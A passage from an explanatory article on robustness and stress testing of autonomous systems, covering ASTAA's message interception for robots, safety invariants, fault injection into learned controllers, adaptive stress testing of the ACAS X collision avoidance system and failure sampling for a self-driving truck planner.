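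On ten operating systems that followed the POSIX standard, the average failure rate per function ranged from 10% to 23%. On three of them, one function crashed the whole system. Shelton, Koopman and Devale (2000), in *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*, then ran more than two million tests on six versions of Windows, and similar tests on Linux. Very simple programs could crash Windows 95, 98 and CE, but the team saw no such crashes on Windows NT, Windows 2000 or Linux.

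Ballista eventually covered 30 systems, and most had failure rates above 10%. It found 57 functions where a single bad call from a program could crash the entire operating system. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018), the main paper on ASTAA, reports these totals. Each failure rate is the share of Ballista's tests that a system failed. The team chose many of the tests to cause trouble, so the rates don't indicate how often the systems failed in daily use.

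### From function calls to live messages

Calling a robot's software once with invalid input is a poor test, because many components do nothing of interest until others have started up and sent them a map, a position and a destination. A robot also has to be safe throughout a run, whereas much conventional software only has to deliver a correct result at the end.

ASTAA therefore uses whole runs of the robot as test cases. The tester first writes a specification from the robot's documents, listing the message types, the startup and shutdown procedures, and the safety invariants, for example that the robot must not move while someone is pressing the emergency stop. This step is mostly manual, and the later ones are largely automatic.

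ASTAA then generates rules for altering messages. A rule might replace the forward speed with −1 in every speed message between the 12th and the 15th second of a run. The tool picks the times at random and takes the values from a dictionary that the team took from Ballista and extended. It usually leaves timestamps and sequence numbers alone, because components tend to reject messages with wrong ones before their deeper code runs.

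During the run, ASTAA intercepts the messages between components, changes those that the rules select and passes on the rest. Hutchison and colleagues call this interception testing. They needed it mainly because robots contain control loops, in which each sensor reading affects the next action and each action affects the next reading.

Suppose a rover should drive at 2 metres per second, but its wheel controller measures 1.8. The controller increases the power, the wheels turn faster and the next reading is higher. Playing back recorded readings would break this loop, because the recording cannot respond to the extra power. The controller might then misbehave only because its readings no longer matched its actions. With interception, the tester can falsify one reading and let the rover produce the others, to see whether the controller recovers from a single bad value.

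Intercepting messages takes effort because the tester has to reroute the network's messages through the tool. Where this was impractical, the team inserted false messages among the real ones. Some components, such as a planner that takes in a map and returns a route, have no control loop. The team could test these alone by replaying an altered recording. They found more than half of all the bugs by testing subsystems separately.

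While the robot runs, ASTAA checks for crashes and hangs, and compares the messages on the network with the safety invariants. It also records every message, altered or not, because the same rules may not cause the same failure twice.

If the system allows replay, ASTAA then reduces the log. It first uses delta debugging, a standard method that removes batches of messages, replays the rest and checks whether the failure still occurs. It then identifies which fields of the remaining messages matter and what values they must have to cause the failure. This may leave a developer with a single message to examine instead of thousands.

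### What the bugs had in common

Over five years, Hutchison and colleagues tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned vehicles for land, sea and air. They analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of these projects but could not disclose results for the others, even in aggregate. Three of the researchers classified each bug by hand and settled disagreements by discussion.

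For 133 bugs, the researchers could determine whether the failure depended on other messages before or after the false one. It did for 74 of them, of which 36 needed earlier messages, 14 needed later messages and 24 needed both. One vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because its software compared the limit with the signed speed. A vehicle reversing at 5 metres per second has a speed of −5, which is below any positive limit. A tester would see this failure only after putting the vehicle into reverse. Later messages matter when, for example, a component averages its recent readings and a bad value takes effect only as more readings arrive.

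Most of the bugs were nevertheless easy to trigger. A single bad value in one field triggered 42% of them, and another 22% needed several bad fields in one message. Only 12 bugs, or 8%, required the tester to inject bad data more than once. About 5% appeared without any corruption, typically because of configuration errors.

Triggering a bug often required particular values in the message's other fields too, and some bugs depended on 10 to 14 fields. Interception helps here too, because a live message already has nearly all of those values. If a tester generated messages at random and each of 14 fields had a one in ten chance of being right, only one message in a hundred trillion would have all 14 right.

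Crash and hang checks caught about 69% of the bugs, but that figure is misleading because many of the robots had no written safety specification, so testers could look for little besides crashes. In one system that did have a specification, 64% of the bugs violated it without causing a crash or a hang. For some other robots, the testers inferred safety rules from the documentation and found 19 more bugs, most of which the developers fixed.

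Many of the bugs would have been simple to fix, whereas the pedestrian detector has no such quick fix. Checks on single values could have prevented 58 bugs, and consistency checks, such as whether the size of an image equals its width times its height, could have prevented 40. Only 14 would have got past both.

The bugs that Hutchison and colleagues describe finding with ASTAA are missing checks, faulty arithmetic and bad configuration files, all in ordinary code. Such code surrounds the learned components in many robots, and its faults can injure people just as badly, but a robot that passes these tests may still fail to recognise a person in a valid image. Most of the systems tested were prototypes, so finished products may have fewer such bugs. The team did not compare ASTAA with any other method, so the results don't show how many of the bugs ordinary testing would have found.

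### The speed check and the value that is not a number

A single value, NaN ("not a number"), could disable the speed limit on one of the robots. The format computers use to store most measurements includes NaN as the result of calculations with no defined answer, such as 0 divided by 0. A component that calculates speed as distance over time could produce NaN if two readings had the same position and timestamp.

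Two properties of NaN make it dangerous. Any arithmetic with NaN gives NaN, so it spreads from one calculation to the next. And a program that checks whether NaN is greater than 5, less than 5 or equal to 5 gets "false" every time.

The robot's software checked whether the current speed was greater than the limit. With a limit of 5, a speed of 6 gives "true" and the robot has to slow down, while a speed of 4 gives "false" and the robot carries on. NaN also gives "false", so as long as the reading was NaN, the software never found the robot to be over the limit, and the robot sped up indefinitely.

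A crash check would not detect this, because the program runs normally. Reversing the test would be safer: the robot would continue only if its speed was at or below the limit, and brake otherwise. A NaN speed would then make the robot brake. The programmer would still have to compare the absolute speed, or the reversing vehicle would not brake.

Large numbers caused a similar problem in a system that brought angles into the normal range by repeatedly subtracting a full turn, about 6.28 radians. The usual number format keeps only about 16 digits, so subtracting 6.28 from 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰ again. Given a large enough angle, the system kept subtracting forever.

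### Writing the invariants

Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, looked at how many failures testers miss if they check only for crashes. The problem was clearest in an unmanned ground vehicle platform, the only one of their commercial and defence systems that came with a concrete safety specification, where 22 of the 27 bugs showed up only as violated invariants. In four open-source robots, 9 of 34 bugs did, though the team estimated these counts instead of diagnosing each fault. The share may be smaller partly because the testers had few safety rules to work with. Every system they tested had at least one failure that a crash check would have missed.

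Several of the invariants were simple enough to use on almost any robot. One limits the time between messages, since a planner that reports an obstacle too late cannot prevent a collision. If the documents don't specify a limit, the testers suggest raising an alarm when a gap is three times the longest one in normal operation. On the ground vehicle, these alarms led them to potential infinite loops.

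Even without corrupted input, ArduPilot, a drone platform, exceeded its speed limit while keeping its speed in each of two directions below that limit. For example, if the limit is 5 metres per second, a drone moving north at 4 metres per second and east at 4 metres per second has an actual speed of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 metres per second.

Zizyte and colleagues report that negative and NaN speeds broke the limit in several systems. They suspect that developers had written the check as "not (speed < limit)". That would explain the negative speeds but not the NaN values, because "NaN < limit" is false, so the whole expression is true and the check would report a violation. The simpler check described above explains both.

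Another invariant is that a robot must not hit itself. The testers draw a box around each part of the robot in a simulator and check whether any boxes overlap. An invalid joystick message made the arm of the Niryo One, an open-source robot, hit its own body.

Writing such rules takes time and knowledge of the robot, and people tend to leave some out. Katz, Hutchison and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, tried to do without them by looking for unusual program behaviour. They ran a robot's software on normal inputs, recorded such things as the number of machine instructions and memory writes, and grouped similar runs into clusters. A new run p received the score

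score(p) = min over clusters C of d(p, C) / a(C),

where d(p, C) is the distance from the run to the centre of the cluster and a(C) is the average distance of the cluster's own members. A score above 1 means that the run is further from every cluster than that cluster's members typically are, and the method reports an anomaly.

On a simulated Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot, crash checks caught only 6% of the runs that violated handwritten invariants. The best version of the anomaly detector caught 50%. A quarter of its alarms were for runs that violated no invariant, though some of those may have been real failures that the invariants did not cover. The detector records how a program executes but not the values it handles, so it can easily miss a robot that breaks its speed limit while executing much the same instructions as usual. It is useful where nobody has written invariants, but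 it does not replace a speed check, which takes only a few lines of code.

### From a faulty component to an outside input

Developers can question a test's validity by objecting that the corrupted internal message would never occur in practice. In one case, ASTAA could drive a robot arm to an unlimited negative angle, far enough to hit the robot's own base. The developers dismissed the report as implausible. They fixed the bug only after they accidentally triggered it on the real robot a few weeks later and the arm badly damaged the expensive tool at its end.

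*Robustness Inside Out Testing* (2020), by Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, describes a way to answer the objection. Testers first find a fault in a single component, which is much faster than testing the whole robot. They then search for ordinary outside inputs that trigger the fault.

In the team's example, a corrupted recording of a few thousand messages crashed the component that plans and drives the route of the Husky, a wheeled rover. Delta debugging reduced the recording to one map update, in which only the fields x and y mattered. The tool then varied these fields, which showed that the component crashed when x times y was negative or very large.

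Next, the tool varied the outside inputs to find out which ones influence x and y. It compared the resulting internal values with those from runs in which the inputs stayed fixed. The rover's velocity and destination both had an effect. An optimisation algorithm then adjusted them to bring x and y closer to the values that cause the crash. It found that the rover's software crashed when the destination lay in a narrow strip along the lower edge of the map.

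Such destinations look normal, so no dictionary of exceptional values would contain them. Katz and colleagues calculate that random testing would need about 60,000 attempts for a 90% chance of hitting the strip, even if the testers already knew which inputs to vary. Each attempt would have about a 1 in 26,000 chance.

However, they had to modify the Husky's code for this demonstration. The original software ignores those map updates, so no outside input could trigger the fault in the robot as sold. The example shows that the method can work, but not how often it would find a route in unmodified robots. If the search finds no route, one may still exist.

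### Similar tests for learned controllers

Interception has since become a common technique. *ROS Help Desk*, a 2025 paper on a debugging assistant, uses a small program that corrupts, delays or drops camera and laser-scanner messages in a robot running ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, lists newer fuzzers such as RoboFuzz that check for violations of physical limits as well as crashes.

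Researchers now also corrupt the inputs and outputs of learned components. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) had a simulated arm pick up and move blocks, following plans from either a language model, Llama 3, or a conventional script. When sensor data was delayed, the grip slipped or targets were out of reach, the two planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs. When Joy corrupted the plan itself, the script succeeded in all 15 runs and the language model in none.

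The second result is weak evidence about the language model. The fault damaged the model's plan because that plan passes through the system as text, while the script's plan is never in text form and so was unaffected. Ordinary validation code rejected each damaged plan before it could move the arm. All 15 runs were failures if the software was required to finish the task, but it did what it should if it was only required to avoid dangerous movements.

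In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two trained controllers that turn camera images directly into movements of a simulated two-armed robot. They used eight kinds of fault, such as hiding an object from the cameras, changing an object's friction or delaying one arm. For each run, they confirmed that the fault had taken effect and checked safety separately from task success. The robot violated a safety requirement in 182 (35%) of 515 valid tests. In 82 of those it still completed its task, so checking only task success would have missed the violation.

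EAST's systematic choice of tests did not find failures more often than random choice. Random valid faults caused violations in 36% of tests and revealed more distinct kinds of failure, 39 compared with 27. EAST did have better coverage, trying all 74 possible combinations of task, controller and fault in each of five repetitions, while random choice tried 59 to 63.

It is less clear how many of the violations the faults caused. The 600 runs without a fault had a violation rate of zero, but they could not have registered any violations, because EAST counts a safety failure only after the robot has encountered an injected fault. In a preliminary experiment, five very different faults, from altered friction to swapped words in an instruction, each gave a violation rate of 33.5% or 34%. The rates would probably differ more if the faults were the main cause. Some of the violations may come from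 errors the controllers make even without a fault.

With learned controllers, a tester also has to check that the network uses the corrupted input. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a robustness benchmark, adds errors of up to 5 cm and 8 degrees to a robot's readings of its own position. The success rates of two models, NORA and MolmoAct, stayed exactly the same because their code never passes these readings to the network. A third model, π0.5, receives them, but its first movement changed no more than it does by chance between identical runs. X-VLA needs the readings to work out where to move its hand, and its success rate fell by about 20 percentage points.

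*PredVLA* (2026) presents a very small controller that depends even more heavily on body-position data. Replacing a quarter of that data with data from an unrelated run lowered success by 4 to 6 percentage points on two sets of tasks and by 50 points on a third. Replacing half of the camera data changed success by less than 5 points on all three.

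## An aircraft collision avoidance system searched for its most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. ASTAA does not estimate how likely its corrupted messages are, which is why the developers of the robot arm could dismiss its report as implausible. AST searches using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Testers have since used AST on road vehicles, including a commercial truck.

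### How ACAS X computes its advice

Large airliners carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the US Congress made compulsory after an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the aircraft would soon pass too close to each other, it uses a large set of handwritten rules to choose between climbing and descending. ACAS X replaces these rules with a table of numbers.

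*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how a computer fills in the table. Engineers first describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the positions and velocities of the aircraft, up to 10 million combinations), actions (the possible pieces of advice, including none), the probability of each next state after each action, and penalties. The penalty is large for a near-collision and small for giving advice, with an extra penalty for reversing earlier advice or demanding a steeper climb.

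The computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision, a method called dynamic programming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and a piece of advice carries a penalty of 1. One second before the aircraft meet, they are in a state where giving no advice leads to a near-collision 5% of the time and advising "climb" leads to one 1% of the time. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for no advice and 0.01 × 1,000 + 1 = 11 for "climb", so the table records "climb" and a penalty of 11 for that state. The computer then moves back another second and uses the recorded penalties for the states that may follow. The calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 MB. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state from its sensors once a second and looks up the best advice.

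Some of the resulting behaviour surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the table sometimes delays an alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher, though no programmer wrote a rule for this. ACAS X contains no neural network, but its table is about as hard for a person to interpret as a network's weights.

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in 2018. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it for fixed-wing aircraft in 2020 but, according to The Air Current, has yet to certify a commercial version. EU rules have let airliners carry either ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, or the current version of TCAS since 10 March 2025, according to FlightGlobal. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that nobody had deployed ACAS Xa in Europe, and quotes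 a manufacturer who expects it to enter use between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress speeds up the process. So there is no airline service record to compare with the failures that Lee and colleagues found in simulation.

### What the testers had, and what counted as a failure

Lee and colleagues belonged to the team that validated ACAS X for the FAA, but they received the prototypes only as compiled software, so they tested the system as a black box. They could start it, advance it one step at a time and read its advice, but they could not see the internal information it carried from each step to the next. They built and fully controlled the rest of the simulation, including the sensors, pilots and aircraft.

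A run failed if it contained a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same moment, less than 100 feet apart vertically. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the corresponding safety invariant as

□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100),

where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet, □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Aircraft that pass 200 feet apart horizontally but 1,000 feet apart vertically satisfy it. The test oracle is as simple as the one for the speed-limit function, since the simulator records every position exactly.

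The only disturbances were the pilots' intended commands for speed, turn and climb, which the simulator drew at random every second from a model that Lincoln Laboratory at MIT had fitted to radar recordings of American air traffic. The sensors had no noise. When ACAS X gave advice, the pilots followed it perfectly, starting five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after any later one. Until then, they continued what they were doing.

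### Why the most likely failure matters

It is easy to make a collision avoidance system fail. If two aircraft approach each other in level flight, safely separated in altitude, and one dives at the other just before they pass, no advice can help pilots who take five seconds to react. Engineers could make ACAS X warn of every aircraft that might do this, but pilots would then get alerts on many normal flights. Lee and colleagues therefore wanted to know which failures were likely enough to be worth preventing despite the extra alerts.

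Write x_t for the disturbance at step t, s_t for the state of the simulation, p(x_t | s_t) for the probability of that disturbance in that state, and E for the set of failure states. For a run that ends at step T, AST looks for the disturbances that

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T ∈ E.

Suppose two sequences of three disturbances both end in a near-collision. Sequence A has three slightly unusual manoeuvres with a probability of 0.1 each, so the probability of the sequence is their product, 0.001. Sequence B has two ordinary manoeuvres with a probability of 0.5 each and a violent one with a probability of 0.001, which gives 0.00025. A is four times as likely as B, even though two of B's three manoeuvres are more likely than any in A.

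### From the objective to a reward

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards instead of multiplying them. Adding the probabilities would wrongly rank B above A, with 1.001 for B and 0.3 for A. AST adds their logarithms instead, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. With natural logarithms, A scores −2.30 − 2.30 − 2.30 = −6.91, which is the logarithm of 0.001, and B scores −0.69 − 0.69 − 6.91 = −8.29, the logarithm of 0.00025. A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the sums rank the sequences in the same order as the products.

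The reward in Lee and colleagues' version has three parts:

- log p(x_t | s_t) at every step before the end of the run;
- a bonus R_E if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the miss distance, the shortest distance between the aircraft at any point in the run.

The miss distance tells the search which harmless runs came close to disaster.

The bonus has to be large, because a quiet flight is far more probable than a near-collision. Suppose harmless run C consists of three manoeuvres with a probability of 0.9 each, and its miss distance costs 2 points. It scores −0.32 − 2 = −2.32 and beats A's −6.91, so A needs a bonus of more than 4.59 to come out ahead. In general, if P is the product of a run's probabilities, every failing run F outranks every harmless run H only if

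R_E > log P(H) − log P(F) − d(H)

for all such pairs. Since d is never negative, a bonus greater than the largest possible difference in log probability between two runs is always enough. If a run has 50 steps and every disturbance has a probability between 0.001 and 0.5, that difference is 50 × log(0.5 / 0.001), or about 311.

No such limit exists when p is a probability density, as it is for continuous quantities such as a turn rate, because densities can be arbitrarily close to zero. The tester can then only choose a bonus large enough for all the runs likely to matter. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) avoid the problem by giving a failure no bonus and a harmless run a heavy penalty. For ACAS X, they set the penalty to infinity and do not use the miss distance. This guarantees the right order, but a near miss scores no better than a run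 in which the aircraft never came close.

Once the aircraft come closer than the threshold, the severity of the failure doesn't affect the reward. The bonus is the same whether they pass 5 feet or 90 feet apart, and the reward then depends only on the probability.

### Random seeds in place of hidden states

A search of this kind normally saves the state of a promising run and tries several continuations from there. Part of the state was hidden inside ACAS X, so Lee and colleagues could not save it and controlled the simulator's random numbers instead.

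A computer produces "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a value called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. At each step, the search gives the simulator a seed. The simulator uses it to draw the pilots' commands, advances by one second, and returns the probability of what it drew, whether a near-collision has occurred, and the miss distance. To return to the fifth second of an earlier run, the search restarts the simulation and replays the same five seeds. This restores the internal state of ACAS X without anyone having to observe it. Developers can also use the list of seeds to reproduce a failure exactly. Both uses require every random event in the simulator to depend on the seed.

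One drawback is that neighbouring seeds can produce unrelated manoeuvres. Seed 1,000 may produce a gentle left turn and seed 1,001 a steep climb, so the search cannot make a promising manoeuvre slightly sharper by adjusting its seed. For less closed simulators, the JuliaHub documentation for AdaStress, a software package for AST, describes an alternative in which the search draws the disturbances directly.

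Lee and colleagues chose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games. The start of the encounter is the root of the tree, each branch is a seed, and each node stands for the sequence of seeds that leads to it. Every iteration simulates one complete run:

1. At a node it has visited before, the search either tries a new seed or reuses an old one. It tries a new one if the number of seeds already tried there is below k × N^α, where N is the number of visits. With the team's settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, this allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits.
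2. Otherwise, it picks the old seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the average reward from that point on, n is the number of times the search has used the seed there, and c is 100. After 100 visits, a seed used 50 times gets 30 points on top of its average and a seed used twice gets 152. The search will thus return to the neglected seed unless its average is at least 121 points worse.
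3. When the run reaches a new node, the search adds it to the tree and completes the run with random seeds.
4. The search updates the averages along the path, and keeps the whole run if it is the best so far.

Random seeds produce common manoeuvres more often than rare ones because the simulator draws from the disturbance model. Without the averages, the search would be ordinary random simulation. The averages steer more and more runs towards encounters that have already proved dangerous.

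### Searching for cases where only the new system fails

ACAS X is meant to replace TCAS, which works well, so Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters that TCAS resolves and ACAS X does not. They call this differential adaptive stress testing. Two copies of the simulator run side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS. The reward includes R_E if the ACAS X run fails and −d₁ if it does not, plus −R_E if the TCAS run fails and +d₂ if it does not. The log probabilities from both runs are also added at each step. The tree search needs no change, because it still supplies seeds and gets back a single number.

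Part of the difference in outcome may be due to the pilots and not to the advice, because the same seed produces the same manoeuvres only while the two systems give the same advice. Once the advice differs, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can make the pilots act differently in the two simulators. The search also does not strictly target the most likely difference between the systems, because the term +d₂ rewards a wide miss in the TCAS run. It may therefore rank an improbable encounter with a wide miss above a more probable one with a narrow miss.

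### What the searches found

Each of the four experiments searched a number of starting situations separately. Runs lasted at most 50 steps of one second.

| Experiment | Starting situations | Iterations for each | Near mid-air collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | In 18 situations |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | In 25 situations |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 28, from 10 situations |
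| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 39, from 22 situations |

The testers picked starting positions likely to lead to trouble, and the search then picked disturbances to make it worse, so the 18 out of 100 is not a failure rate. Lee and colleagues point out that in the other 82 situations, a failure may have been impossible or the search may have missed it.

The team sorted the two-aircraft failures by hand and found that most had more than one cause. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. In one of these, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb, but by the time the pilot responded the aircraft had dropped below the other one, so climbing brought the two together, and ACAS X reversed its advice too late. In other failures, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended steeply, or a pilot manoeuvred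 hard against the advice during the delay, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards the other's altitude.

Lee and colleagues give the altitude-crossing failure a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This figure is useful only for rough comparisons with other failures from the same model. It is not the probability that the failure will happen on a flight, because a density depends on the units of measurement and this one leaves out the probability of the starting position.

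The most instructive failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. When it advises one pilot to climb, it sends the other aircraft a message not to climb. In a group of three, one aircraft may receive "do not climb" from one neighbour and "do not descend" from the other. It then stays level and the others go around it. The search found encounters in which all three aircraft received contradictory messages, so all three kept the same vertical rate and flew towards each other. This is a weakness in the design and does not depend on reckless flying. The developers already knew of it, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it, but the search found it without any information about how the coordination worked. The tests do not show how often the failure would occur in service, because the testers placed the three aircraft evenly on a circle and pointed them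 all at its centre.

In the differential experiment, ACAS X mostly failed when aircraft were climbing or descending very fast. In one encounter, each aircraft was approaching the other's altitude at more than 70 feet per second. With TCAS, which gave no instruction, they passed safely. ACAS X told both to level off, but they crossed altitudes before the pilots could comply, and its next, stronger instruction pushed them back together. In another encounter, TCAS prevented the near-collision by warning the pilots earlier. Lee and colleagues trace such cases to ACAS X alerting pilots late, which also spares them many unnecessary alerts. TCAS tended to reverse its advice. In one encounter it did so after the aircraft had crossed, and they crossed three times in total before the near-collision.

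The team found it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more failures of its own (39 against 28). But the search kept the ten best paths from each starting situation, and paths from the same situation tend to resemble each other, so it is fairer to compare the number of situations, 22 against 10. If neither system were better, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. Much larger simulations support the same conclusion more strongly. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours and found ACAS Xa safer overall. TCAS did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system, which is the kind of exception differential testing is meant to find.

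Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with random simulation, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while random simulation found none in any of the 100 situations. Random choice had done about as well as systematic choice in the robot-arm tests by Tian and colleagues, but failures were common there, and guidance helps when failures are rare. It is less clear how AST compares with other guided methods, because this test compared it only with random simulation.

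### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the chance of failure

Corso and colleagues distinguish finding the most likely failure from two related tasks. One is falsification, which looks for any disturbances that make the system break its specification. Falsification algorithms usually work by minimising a margin of safety, and many go on to look for the worst violation. If sequence A brought the aircraft within 90 feet of each other and sequence B within 5 feet, such an algorithm would select B, whereas AST would select A. Falsification needs only the range of disturbances to consider, so it suits testers who don't know how likely the disturbances are. However, it may return a failure that would never occur in practice.

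The other task is to estimate the probability of failure, which is the sum of the probabilities of all failing sequences. Suppose sequence A, with its probability of 0.001, is the most likely failure, and 50 others have a probability of 0.0002 each. The total is 0.011, and A accounts for only an eleventh of it. Koren and colleagues write that the most likely failure provides a bound on the likelihood of failures, since all others are at most as likely. This is true of each individual sequence if the search has found the maximum, but the sum can be much larger. They warn that AST can settle on a sequence that is only better than its neighbours, in which case the bound fails even for individual sequences.

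Lincoln Laboratory estimated the probability of a near-collision for both systems by simulating large sets of encounters. In results that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the probability was 20% lower with ACAS X in a set of about 6 million encounters, 17% lower in a set of 75 million and 54% lower in a set of 100,000. These differences show how much the estimate depends on which encounters are simulated. Developers also can't learn from these estimates why the remaining failures occur, which they need to know to prevent them.

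A developer who repairs only the most likely failure may overlook quite different ones that are nearly as likely. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a method that samples from all failures in proportion to their probability. In the example above, A would make up about 9% of the sample and the other 50 sequences the rest. In simulated traffic at a road junction, the method found more collisions than the others tested in the paper. However, it requires an estimate of the probability of failure from every state, so it does not suit software whose state is hidden.

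### When the disturbance model is wrong

AST ranks failures by the probabilities it is given, so one wrong probability can change the ranking. Suppose pilots make the violent manoeuvre in sequence B with a probability of 0.01, instead of the 0.001 used in the model. B's true probability is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025, two and a half times that of A. AST would still report A, so the developers would start with the less urgent problem.

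Such errors are hard to avoid even with good data. Lincoln Laboratory fitted its model to a large body of radar recordings, yet Lee and colleagues believe that it overstates how often pilots swerve suddenly towards another aircraft. The simulator left out the early warning of nearby traffic that real pilots get before any instruction to climb or descend. Sometimes there are no data. For their junction, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer assumed that another driver brakes or accelerates moderately with a probability of 0.01 per time step and sharply with a probability of 0.001. "Most likely" therefore means most likely under these assumed figures, which they say should be determined by real driving data.

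The search cannot find a disturbance to which the model assigns zero probability. The pilots in Lee and colleagues' simulator always eventually followed the system's instructions, so the search could not have found a repeat of the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. In that collision, TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. EUROCONTROL's estimate of how much ACAS Xa improved safety over TCAS also depended on whether pilots obeyed. The improvement was 16% to 24% when all pilots followed their instructions and about 47% when one pilot did not.

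The same kind of gap can affect the system under test, because the ACAS X table also comes from a model. An early version gave 38% more advice than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways, which Kochenderfer and colleagues attributed to their model not explicitly including such approaches. A search for near-collisions would not have revealed the problem, because unnecessary advice does not count as a failure in such a search. A search also cannot reveal an error that the system's model and the tester's model share. Testers can reduce this risk by building the disturbance model from separate data and repeating the search under different assumptions, such as a pilot who ignores the advice.

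## A commercial truck planner tested in simulation

Researchers had mostly tried searches like AST on simple academic driving programs. Commercial driving software fails far less often, so it was unclear whether such a search would find any failures in it. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested this on the software of a commercial self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. The team came from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks and helped fund the work.

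The team tested the planner, the part of the software that chooses the truck's path and speed. It generates candidate paths, selects one using a hierarchy of rules and then optimises it for safety and comfort. The team describes no learned component in the planner. The learned part of a self-driving vehicle is usually perception, which turns camera images and laser scans into a list of nearby objects and their positions. Here the simulator supplied the positions, and the team added errors to them. The test therefore shows how the planner handles errors that a perception system might make, but not which errors a real system makes.

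As with ASTAA, the search altered only the messages that reached the planner, so the planner remained a black box.

### The cut-in and the noise

The truck drives along a highway and another vehicle cuts in ahead of it. At every time step, the search shifts the position at which the truck perceives the nearest vehicle. A run fails if the two vehicles collide.

The disturbance model is a normal distribution centred on the true position. Its standard deviations grow with distance:

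σ_x = 0.02x + 1 and σ_y = 0.00625y + 0.2,

where x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the side, in metres. For a car 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, σ_x is 2 metres and σ_y about 0.23 metres. At 10 metres ahead, σ_x falls to 1.2 metres. About two thirds of the errors in each direction are smaller than the standard deviation.

Warner and colleagues treat the model as a specification of the worst accuracy that a sensor on the truck is allowed to have. They did not measure these figures on a real sensor.

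The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs with errors drawn at random from this model. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead, collided in 40.1% of its runs. A search that finds collisions with the formula might therefore fail to find any with the commercial planner.

### How diffusion-based failure sampling works

Besides AST, the team used diffusion-based failure sampling, which Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, developed because searches for a single best failure tend to return the same one again and again. It aims to draw from the distribution of all failures,

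p*(x | failure) ∝ 1[collision] × p(x).

Here x is a sequence of position errors, p(x) is its probability density under the disturbance model, and 1[collision] equals 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. Sequences that don't cause a collision get zero density, and the rest keep their relative likelihoods. A tester could sample from the same distribution by running random simulations and discarding those without a collision, but none of the truck's 2,000 runs ended in one.

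A diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, takes over the drawing. Its training starts from known sequences and mixes a little more randomness into them at each step k,

x_k = √(1 − β_k) × x_{k−1} + √β_k × ε,

where ε is fresh random noise and β_k sets how much of it goes in. After enough steps nothing recognisable remains. The network learns to undo the steps one by one, so it can later start from pure noise and arrive at a new sequence that resembles the ones it trained on. During training, it also receives a number for how close each run came to failure. The tester can then request sequences of a chosen degree of danger.

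The whole method runs as follows.

1. Draw sequences of errors at random from the disturbance model. Simulate each one and record the shortest distance between the two vehicles.
2. Train the network on the sequences and their distances.
3. Set a threshold at the distance that separates the most dangerous 30% of the runs from the rest.
4. Request new sequences from the network, with target distances spread evenly between the threshold and a collision.
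5. Simulate the new sequences and record the distances they actually produce, because the network often misses its target.
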